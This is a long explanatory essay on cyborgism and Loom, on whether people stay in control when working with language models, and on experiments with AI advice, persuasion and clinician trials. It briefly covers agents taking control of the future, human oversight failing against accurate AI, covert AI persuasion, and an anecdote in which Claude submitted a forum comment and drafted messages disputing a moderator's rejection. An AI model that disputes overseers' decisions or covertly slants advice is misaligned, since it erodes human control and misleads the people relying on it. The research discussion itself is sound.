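If conceptual alignment research is the part that people are least able to check, they could keep doing it themselves. Dupuis and janus (2023) proposed this in *Cyborgism* as an alternative to OpenAI's plan for automated research assistants. Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous janus were alignment researchers, and janus had spent months experimenting with GPT-3. They wanted researchers to use language models to extend their own thinking.

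"Cyborgism" defines a "cyborg" as a person who works with a language model through specialised tools and knows it well enough to predict roughly what it will do. Both contribute to the thinking, but only the person's preferences set its direction. The name came from Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company.

Dupuis and janus expected autonomous agents to take control of the future from people unless people coordinated to prevent it. They hoped to get as much alignment work as possible out of language models before that happened, without making it happen sooner. They therefore judged any use of AI partly by whether developing it would help someone build an autonomous agent.

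### Simulators and their four defects

The proposal relies on base models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Dupuis and janus called such a system a *simulator*, meaning a model that predicts how something will develop and draws from that prediction to produce the next step. janus had introduced the term a few months earlier in *Simulators* (2022), which Conjecture published.

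The term distinguishes the model from the characters it writes. Given the opening of a courtroom drama, a base model can write a determined prosecutor and an equally determined defence lawyer. Each character tries to win the case, but the model was trained only to predict the text and does not aim for either outcome.

Four weaknesses make base models poor research assistants, but Dupuis and janus argued that each becomes an advantage when a person directs the model.

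| Property | Problem in an assistant | Use when a person directs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directedness | It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer | It takes up any line of thought and doesn't resist a change of direction |
| Poor long-term coherence | It loses the thread or repeats itself | It can approach a problem afresh when the person is stuck |
| Loose grounding in reality | It knows only what the text reveals about the situation, and may not know the date | It can reason from false or strange assumptions, as many different characters |
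| High variance | Its output ranges from excellent to nonsense | The person can generate many passages and keep the best |

A base model loses coherence partly because it uses its own output as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. After one wrong answer, the document looks like one that contains wrong answers, so more become likely. A person can remove that evidence by deleting the first wrong answer.

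High variance helps a researcher who can generate many passages and keep the good ones. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's passages contain an idea worth keeping. If she generates 20, she has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one good passage. She still has to recognise it, and as with any delegate that rarely succeeds, she can accept more bad ideas than good ones if she checks carelessly. High variance therefore suits work in which a bad idea does little harm.

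Dupuis and janus objected to training models on human feedback because it removes much of this variety. Researchers use the term *mode collapse* for this effect, where a model gives similar answers however many times someone asks the same question. A company with a public product has to prevent offensive or false answers, but Dupuis and janus thought alignment researchers could tolerate them.

### Why genies and oracles also advance agents

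Dupuis and janus also rejected the compromise of building genies, which only follow orders, or oracles, which only answer questions. They borrowed an example from Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* (2023). A genie that can write and send an angry letter to the coal industry needs the same skills as an agent that campaigns against global warming, and differs mainly in that it stops once the letter is sent.

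Turning a base model into a good oracle requires fixing the same four defects as turning it into an agent, even though an oracle seems safer. The model has to try to answer the question, stay coherent over several steps, know the current facts and be reliable. Fixing these defects supplies much of what an agent was missing. Karnofsky had defended tool AI because the finished system takes no actions. Dupuis and janus objected to the research needed to build an oracle, so their argument would hold even if the finished oracle were perfectly safe.

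Cyborgism's proponents acknowledged that usefulness and agency are hard to separate. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape or how people aim it. But she can't predict the wind perfectly, so to do better she has to install a computer that steers the missile towards its target. Some improvements don't make a tool more like an agent, such as making Wikipedia more accurate. The argument is therefore stronger against training models to plan than against giving them better facts. It also applies to cyborgism to some extent, because the proposal counted on more capable base models, which are also better starting points for agents.

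### Steering with Loom

Their main example of a suitable tool was Loom, an interface that janus had built for GPT-3. Loom uses the model to generate several continuations of the same text and saves them as branches of a tree. The user can continue any branch, edit it, abandon it or return to an earlier point.

Suppose a researcher is thinking about how oversight of hospital software might fail. She types "The discharge software had been right for eleven months, and by the twelfth" and asks for three continuations:

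- "nobody on the ward could remember how to overrule it."
- "the hospital had renamed two wards without telling the people who maintained it."
- "the twelfth month was the twelfth month of the twelfth month."

She prunes the third, which is stuck in a loop. The second describes a kind of failure she already knows about, so she leaves it for later. She continues from the first and asks for two more passages. She prunes one that turns into a ghost story. The other introduces a junior doctor who has never discharged a patient without the software's advice. The researcher had been thinking about doctors who lose a skill and had overlooked those who never learn it. She changes "a junior doctor" to "every doctor hired since the spring" and generates again. She can go back to the renamed wards tomorrow.

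She has written very little and has steered the model mostly by choosing which passages to keep. This works because the model predicts from whatever text it receives. Once she keeps the passage about the junior doctor, that text includes it, and later passages are more likely to be about training.

*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a guide from a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes generating five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than three a few levels down. janus usually generated fewer than five, but occasionally 100 or more, and seldom let the model write more than a paragraph before choosing again.

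*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), the paper behind Loom, proposed having software decide where to branch. Branching is more likely to produce something worth reading where several tokens have a reasonable probability, because the text could plausibly go in different directions. Where the model gives one token a probability above 99 per cent, any alternative will probably make no sense.

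### janus's testimony

Dupuis and janus admitted that much of the evidence for cyborgism was anecdotal. The most detailed account is janus's own, in an appendix to the proposal. janus began using GPT-3 in 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and was soon spending hours a day on it. janus then built an interface that displayed up to a dozen continuations at once, and the writing improved so much that it seemed as if the company had changed the model, though it hadn't. janus's largest tree of continuations grew to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

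janus used the model to explore new concepts, draft posts from outlines and criticise ideas in the voices of simulated researchers. Even so, janus wrote that GPT-3 "has not been massively directly helpful to me for doing alignment research", because it was still too weak. The benefits were indirect. Long practice had taught janus how language models behave, including that they reason better when they write out intermediate steps, which janus described in 2020, about two years before it became widely known.

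This is credible as one person's experience, but it can't show how much Loom contributed. Someone who spends hours a day with a model for six months will learn a lot about it through almost any interface. Reynolds and McDonell had only five test users, three of whom reported a new sense of creative freedom. There seems to be no controlled comparison of researchers who use Loom with those who don't.

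### How the plan could fail

Dupuis and janus thought that cyborgism might not help enough. *The Compleat Cybornaut* gives a reason to expect this, distinguishing "variance friendly" work such as fiction, where an unexpected turn may be welcome, from "variance hostile" work such as scientific papers, where one false claim can make everything after it worse. It puts technical alignment research in the second group, though it allows that models might still help with literature reviews and early ideas. It also warns that users who know less about a subject find it harder to write a good opening and spot invented facts.

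The plan could also speed up the development of agents. A record of a skilled user's choices in Loom shows which continuation she preferred at every step, and a developer could train a model on that record to make those choices without her. Dupuis and janus warned that automating the person's contribution would always be tempting. Yet janus's list of promising next steps included training custom models on records of their users' interactions and feedback. Training that made the models much better partners would probably also make the person easier to replace.

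They worried most that people building more capable AI could use the same tools. They considered avoiding public demonstrations, making the tools awkward for newcomers and restricting access, but expected such barriers to work worst for the most useful tools. They said they were willing to shut the project down if the risk became too great.

### Whether the person steers

The safety case depends on the claim that the person is the only one steering. One reader objected that nobody knows how to tell whether the person in a human-AI pair stays in control. Dupuis agreed that answering this was critical, since the point was to design systems that leave the person fully in control.

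Counting a user's choices gives support to both sides. If she picks one of five continuations at each of ten steps, she selects one of 5¹⁰ possible texts, or nearly ten million, and a different person might well arrive at a very different text. But her choices contain only about as much information as five random letters, while the model has written every word. janus also felt that far more came out of the system than went into it.

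She can reject anything she recognises as bad, but she has much less control over what the model never offers. If all five continuations assume that the hospital should keep its software, choosing among them won't lead her to ask whether it should. She has to notice the assumption and type the question herself. Reynolds and McDonell found that when an interface made generating text easy and editing it hard, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model produced.

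Another commenter thought a person and a model working together might develop aims that neither had before. For example, the person might keep the most exciting passages and the model might produce more like them. The research would then drift towards the dramatic without anyone intending it, even if the base model had no goal of its own.

People may also misjudge how much control they have. One reader who had used AI Dungeon felt "more myself with it, not less". Another described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, so that a character's cruel remark could hurt. That reader also warned about lost sleep and about models continuing a despairing line of thought. janus replied that seeing several continuations at once made each remark feel arbitrary and so less upsetting, but still thought only psychologically resilient people should work this way. These accounts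 show that the harm is possible, but not how common it is.

Other readers accepted that the person steers the model but thought she would be too slow. One cited Amdahl's law and said he would be very surprised if cyborgism made research even 50 per cent faster, which is the gain a researcher would get if a model instantly did a third of her work. *The Compleat Cybornaut* also accepts that the person might slow the work down, leaving her and the model much less productive than an autonomous agent. Another commenter pointed out that her slowness also limits the damage, because a misguided pair can't improve itself faster than she can think.

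### From steering to commissioning

Developers and users instead adopted assistants, which soon became the usual way to use a language model. ChatGPT, a model trained to be an assistant, had appeared a few months before the cyborgism proposal. *Sculpted Interaction* traces the idea of the assistant to safety research and notes that the people who first described it offered no user studies to support it. In 2023 *The Compleat Cybornaut* anticipated that developers might release fewer of their best base models, which would leave cyborgism dependent on weaker open ones.

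Loom remained a specialist tool. A version for the note-taking program Obsidian, celeste's *Loom* (2023), has been downloaded 6,302 times across 59 releases, and some of those downloads may be existing users updating it.

The project's next tool also moved away from base models. In *Pantheon Interface* (2024), a person types her thoughts one at a time, and AI characters respond with questions and comments. She writes all of the main text herself, so she contributes more to it than a Loom user does. The developers planned to use base models for the characters, but these "would always collapse into chaotic nonsense" when the user's writing didn't resemble the text used to set them up. They used chat models instead and kept a base model mainly to predict the user's next thought.

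Each character in Pantheon generates a long list of possible responses and then narrows it to one, so the software now does the pruning. One user looked through the discarded responses and found many better than those that appeared. A developer had noticed this too, and explained that the characters favored surprising responses because they otherwise kept giving the same answers. Mode collapse was a problem, as Dupuis and janus had said, but a repetitive chat model apparently served Pantheon's users better than an erratic base model.

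Better models also reduced the value of choosing at every step. When 5 per cent of passages are good, generating 20 instead of one raises the chance of getting a good one by 59 percentage points. When 95 per cent are good, it raises the chance by only 5 points. Choosing may still be worthwhile for original ideas, because the best of 20 can be far better than a typical one, but users had less reason to read every branch for much routine work. Many experienced users of Claude Code now let it work without approving each action, and researchers at OpenAI give agents tasks that would take a person hours. Both groups specify a result and review it instead of choosing almost every paragraph, as a Loom user does.

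janus also went on to work with agents. *All of janus's Comments + Replies* includes an exchange about a comment that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while operating a computer, had submitted to the forum itself. A moderator initially rejected the comment, and Claude drafted messages to him disputing the decision.

Gwern, who had predicted that agents would displace tools, has since proposed in *Guardian Angel* a personal AI that would learn its user's preferences by asking her for corrections. He presents it as a way of amplifying people, but it would need to ask less often as it got better at predicting her corrections. It could then become a faithful delegate, which Dupuis and janus had feared their own records might produce.

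### Tools for group reasoning

Dupuis moved from individual thinkers to groups and co-founded Mosaic Labs with Sofia Vanhanen to build a discussion platform called Nexus. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, Nexus is for groups of about 20 to 50 people, who state their beliefs and react to one another's. A language model arranges the beliefs on a map. The software then highlights beliefs that divide people who usually agree or unite people who usually disagree. Participants write all the beliefs, and the model influences them mainly by directing their attention.

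*AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists* (2026) calls cyborgism a "close relative" of this broader work. It describes cyborgism as a bet on greatly enhancing a few individuals, while tools for group reasoning aim to help institutions and the public. It also warns that better coordination could help cartels as easily as parliaments.

Researchers have tested group tools much more carefully than they tested Loom. One such tool, the Habermas Machine, uses AI to draft statements meant to express a group's common ground. *Habermas Machine*, a close reading of the experiment, explains that a model predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements, and a simulated election combines the predictions. The system does much of the choosing that Loom leaves to a person. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports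 that participants preferred the AI's statements to human-written ones in 56 per cent of cases. Disagreement fell in the groups that used the system but not in unmediated discussions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people in the UK gave consistent results.

Results were less encouraging in live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided a charity budget, with $7,200 of real money at stake. In each round, each participant proposed a split, talked with the group for five minutes and then proposed a final split. In the larger of two studies, each group did one round without help and one with each of two kinds of AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them.

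The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. This analysis was exploratory and found effects for only some charities, so it needs repeating. Participants said the facilitators made discussions more inclusive, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the result. If the same is true of individuals working with a model, a cyborg's feeling of being in control is poor evidence that she is, and researchers would have to compare her decisions with and without the model to find out.

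## Experiments on people deciding with AI advice, 2020–2026

Researchers have made this comparison many times with people who take advice from AI. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a case and an AI's suggestion, then gives a final answer that the researchers can mark right or wrong. This is the simplest form of augmentation, so the results bear directly on whether outcomes are safer when a person keeps the final decision.

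### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

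The experiments used different scoring systems, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

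On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combination did not achieve synergy. On that imaginary test, adding the AI would raise a person's score by 6.4 points, but the pair would score 2.3 points below the stronger of the two.

The average conceals large differences between tasks.

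| Experiments included | g against the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |

The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and isn't clearly different from zero, but it is clearly better than the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two decisions. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro recommended leaving some tasks entirely to people and others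 entirely to AI.

The last two rows of the table matter more for the future of augmentation, because AI keeps improving. One research team gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to identify fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. The advice made people much more accurate, but they still scored four percentage points lower than the AI alone.

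In another task, participants identified birds in photographs. The AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

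### Newer systems and better-designed experiments

Most of those experiments used older systems that classified images or predicted outcomes, and few used language models. The shortfall also showed some sign of shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

In October 2026, the same researchers reported in *AutoAnalysis* on experiments with generative AI, covering 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The confidence intervals from the two analyses overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown, but generative AI hasn't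 removed it.

Only 171 of the new comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is less secure than the first. Without the most unusual experiments, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and since peer review is slow, many of the models tested were probably well behind those of December 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues delegated most of the work to AI agents, which searched for papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, but called this a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

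Their new analysis suggests that dividing a task between the person and the AI could improve the results. Combinations that did this performed better against both standards. This is only a correlation, and researchers may have divided the work in the tasks that were easiest to divide.

Another possible explanation for the shortfall is that participants had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant attended one session, judged about 30 cases without practice, and was never told the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions that gave this feedback.

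Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its suggestions. With explanations but no feedback, people using AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both, the estimate was +0.30, but it came from only 24 comparisons, and the true effect could easily be zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help when people can find out whether the AI's reasoning tends to be right.

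This criticism of the experiments is fair, but feedback is also scarce in many real jobs. A doctor who sends a patient home may never learn that the patient went to another hospital the next day. An organisation that wants its staff to improve on an AI's advice therefore has to collect outcomes and show them to the people who made the decisions.

### When a person adds accuracy

A short calculation explains why people help weak AI systems and hinder strong ones. Suppose an AI alone is right with probability p. A person sees its answer and makes the final decision. Her final answer is right with probability r when the AI is right, and with probability s when the AI is wrong. Together they are right with probability

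pr + (1 − p)s.

This is greater than p only if

(1 − p)s > p(1 − r).

The left side is the share of all cases in which she corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which she spoils a correct answer. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and she keeps 95 per cent of its correct answers, she spoils 4.5 per cent of all cases. The AI is wrong in 10 per cent, so she must correct more than 45 per cent of its errors to be right more often than the AI alone.

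If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and she is just as careful, she changes a right answer to a wrong one in almost 5 per cent of all cases. The AI is wrong in only 1 per cent, so she lowers accuracy even if she corrects every error. To raise accuracy, she must correct more than the share of the AI's errors shown in the table.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | She keeps 95% of its correct answers | She keeps 99% | She keeps 99.9% |
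|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99% | 9.9% |

A useful reviewer of a very accurate system therefore has to accept its answers nearly all the time and still recognise the rare case in which it is wrong. The bird experiment shows that people can do this when they know the subject. The AI and the participants together were right in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for the AI alone. Even if participants introduced no errors of their own, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors (17 of every 27). In the fake-review experiment, participants introduced more errors than they corrected.

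Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive similar conditions from cases where the person and the AI disagree. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which people facing a much stronger AI stop correcting it. In the calculation, s falls as p rises, so the reviewer becomes less able to catch errors as the standard she has to meet rises.

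Some errors do far more harm than others, so accuracy isn't always the right measure. Suppose an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, and a reviewer keeps 95 per cent of its correct answers and fixes half its errors. In 1,000 cases, she will fix 5 errors and add about 50. She still reduces total harm if each error she fixes is at least ten times as harmful as each one she adds. This could happen in a hospital if she mostly prevents dangerous discharges and her own mistakes are mostly unnecessary admissions. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about high-stakes work, where a person who prevents rare but very harmful errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

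### Measurements from judging AI output

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people correct an AI's errors in tasks close to AI oversight, including recognising unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting deception by models and checking facts. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on nearly 4,000 questions, and took the most common answer from three people on each question.

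Without help, these groups of three answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 65.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet. The groups and the model often made different errors, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 78 per cent of the time, about 13 percentage points more than the model alone.

In one form of assistance, Sonnet gave people up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without revealing which it preferred. This resembles Drexler's suggestion that AI advisers offer several unranked options. The groups' accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points, to 84 per cent, on questions that Sonnet got right when it worked alone, but fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 61.7 per cent, slightly worse than without help and still below the model's.

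For every 1,000 questions, the groups with assistance corrected about 71 of the model's errors and wrongly answered about 107 that the model had got right. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and one of the others was right, people chose the right one in only 11 per cent of responses on one test of deception and 16 per cent on a test of values.

A second method, which used Google's Gemini and gave people the parts of a task where the model had low confidence, raised overall accuracy by two percentage points. But it reduced people's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. In one of the tests, the software had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues did not run these comparisons as a randomised trial, so assistance may not explain all of the difference. The decline is still worrying for oversight,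 because a hospital that measured only overall accuracy could miss it.

Advice can also make people answer when they would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI nearly eliminated these admissions, although the AI's advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on their answers, participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers of their own. Rewards for accuracy made people rely on the AI less and overrule it more often.

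The form of the supporting information also affects how well people check an AI's output. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. Those who saw the relevant passages judged it about as accurately as those who read the full text, and faster. Those who saw explanations written by a language model were also fast, but were less likely to detect errors. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound reasonable without giving the reader the original text to check it against.

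### Pooling independent judgments

A person's judgment can still improve accuracy if she makes it before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose an AI is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, two doctors are each right on 80 per cent, and their errors are all unrelated. A majority vote among the three is right 92.8 per cent of the time. The doctors correctly outvote the AI in 64 per cent of the cases it gets wrong, and wrongly outvote it in only 4 per cent of the cases it gets right.

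Neither doctor is as accurate as the AI, but together they meet the condition because they overrule the AI only when they independently agree. If the doctors saw the AI's answer first, some would adopt its mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, tested pooling diagnoses from physicians and language models. The researchers used 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made on 2,133 written cases, and gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each physician or model produced a diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers matched different names for the same disease, then combined the lists with a formula.

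A diagnosis in first place scores 1, in second place ½, in third place ⅓, and so on. The formula multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the source's past accuracy, then adds up the results. Suppose a doctor and two models, all with equal weights, are diagnosing a patient with abdominal pain.

| Source | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Appendicitis | Kidney stone |
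| Model A | Gastroenteritis | Appendicitis |
| Model B | Diverticulitis | Appendicitis |

Appendicitis scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, while gastroenteritis and diverticulitis score 1 each. If the patient has appendicitis, the pooled answer is correct even though neither model ranked it first, because the models made different mistakes.

The five models together outperformed 85 per cent of the physicians, but adding one physician improved the accuracy of every model. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A physician and a model were also less likely to make the same mistake than two models were. Groups of several physicians and several models did best.

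Zöller and colleagues tested models that are now old, and used written cases that editors may have chosen partly for their teaching value. The researchers expect smaller gains in ordinary practice, where many cases are simpler. They also didn't test what happens when a doctor sees the pooled diagnosis and makes the final decision, so their results provide little evidence about clinicians who take AI advice.

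The method doesn't fit neatly into augmentation or delegation, because people contribute judgments but a formula produces the answer. A hospital could keep a doctor in charge by having her record her diagnosis first and asking a second doctor only when the AI disagrees with her. Zöller and colleagues mention a similar arrangement as a way to save experts' time. The hospital would also have a record of what doctors think without the AI, which could help it notice if their skills declined.

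### How far ahead the AI can get

Pooling eventually fails too if the AI becomes much more accurate than the people. If the AI in the three-way vote is right 99 per cent of the time and the doctors still 80 per cent, the majority is right only 95.7 per cent of the time. At these accuracies, the best weighting would follow the AI even when both doctors disagreed with it, so the doctors would add nothing on a yes-or-no question unless they could also indicate which of their judgments were especially reliable.

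Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, examined how close in accuracy a person and a machine must be to do better together than two people or two machines. They asked 145 people and several image-recognition systems to identify the objects in 4,800 distorted images. Mixed pairs often did better, but only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy. The range was wider when their errors were less correlated, but it was limited even with no correlation. The estimated correlation between people and machines was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people.

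In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI may first become good enough to help a person and later good enough that she should leave the decision to it. Only between those two points can the pair do better than either would alone, and the points move closer together as the AI and the person rely on more of the same information. As the AI improves, a nurse who has talked to the patient can therefore remain useful for longer than one who reads the same record as the software.

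Some recent results suggest that AI has already passed the second point in certain tasks. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people's and language models' forecasts of how business ventures would perform. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the actual results. Averaging it with the best human forecaster's ranking reduced the correlation to 0.67, because the human's less accurate ranking pulled the average away from the model's.

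Even where people still have something to add, it can be hard to know when to use their answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of using confidence scores and other signals to choose between human and AI answers. Even the best rule for each combination of data and signals was, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better of the two. People held much of the information needed to reach 78 per cent accuracy, but the rules couldn't identify when to use it.

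Researchers can try to make an AI's errors more useful when its forecasts are pooled with people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) includes instructions for a model to guess too high on purpose if people are probably guessing too low, so that the errors cancel in the average. This may make sense when a formula combines the forecasts, but the model's forecast would badly mislead someone who sees nothing else, so an AI that improves a pooled forecast isn't necessarily a good adviser.

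### AI against expert persuaders

In the experiments described so far, any errors in the AI's advice were accidental. Augmentation also has to work when the AI is trying to change the person's mind, perhaps because its training gave it an incentive to slant its advice.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can persuade people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems, ordinary people, elite debaters or professional canvassers. In the first three experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000.

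The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seemed to come mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants usually couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

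A veto offers little protection if the person holding it can't tell which claims are false. An organisation could limit the length and speed of advice. This would probably make the advice less persuasive, but it might also remove useful information.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. This fading matters more for elections than for a decision made at the end of the conversation. A doctor persuaded to discharge a patient, for example, would have done so long before the effect faded.

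### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a topic with someone who would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) looked at everyday use instead. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned some participants to eight weeks with a version that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

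This covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A separate group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that the covert persuasion would change support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, though this figure could easily be zero, and that the open persuasion would change it by 21 points.

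One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered it. The remarks were also brief, and people who received more of them weren't more persuaded. Even this restrained approach hurt the chatbot's provider, since participants found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

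The result is reassuring about chatbots that bring politics into other conversations, but less reassuring about AI advisers. A doctor who asks software about a patient has already raised the subject, so the software doesn't have to introduce it. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced account and others a more favourable one. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

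The participants judged a broad political or social question, whereas a doctor can compare the advice with an examination, test results and her own training. This may make her harder to mislead, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for it by repeating the same prompts and comparing the answers over time. A hospital could check its own AI this way by resubmitting old cases. To test whether its doctors could still resist bad advice, it would also have to put some wrong recommendations into a training exercise and count how many the doctors corrected.

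## Trials of AI advice to clinicians, 2024–2026

Researchers have tested AI advice to clinicians using written cases and real patients. Written cases have agreed answers, so they show how well doctors use advice. Trials with patients can also show whether doctors' decisions affect patients' health. The trials below used versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer models have far surpassed, so the results are better evidence of how clinicians respond to advice than of how good AI advice has become.

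### Doctors with an ordinary chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them.

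For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors using GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on the same cases.

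The doctors scored 16 points lower than the system they could consult, even though every surviving transcript shows that they used it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have asked it poor questions. The researchers had refined their own prompt, whereas the doctors received no training, and 14 of the 50 had used such a chatbot once or never. The trial did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that the doctors received good answers and rejected them.

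The scores may exaggerate the difference in medical judgment. Only 4 of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 were for the possible diagnoses and the evidence about them. This favours a model that can write thorough lists over a doctor who spends about nine minutes on a case. GPT-4's score also came from only three attempts at each of six cases. People had already examined the patients and selected the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues warned against treating the result as support for AI diagnosis without a doctor.

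GPT-4 was more helpful in a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those who had only the usual sources.

### A routine for working with the AI

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and marking scheme to test whether a better-designed routine would help doctors more. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions for working with a doctor, without retraining it. The doctor began by pasting in the whole case.

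The model first analysed the case by itself, ranking five possible diagnoses and suggesting seven next steps. The doctor had to submit only three of each, but the researchers wanted the longer lists to broaden her thinking. The model could then produce a table that combined its diagnoses with hers, showed who had proposed each one and commented on the evidence. The doctor could question the model before submitting her final answers.

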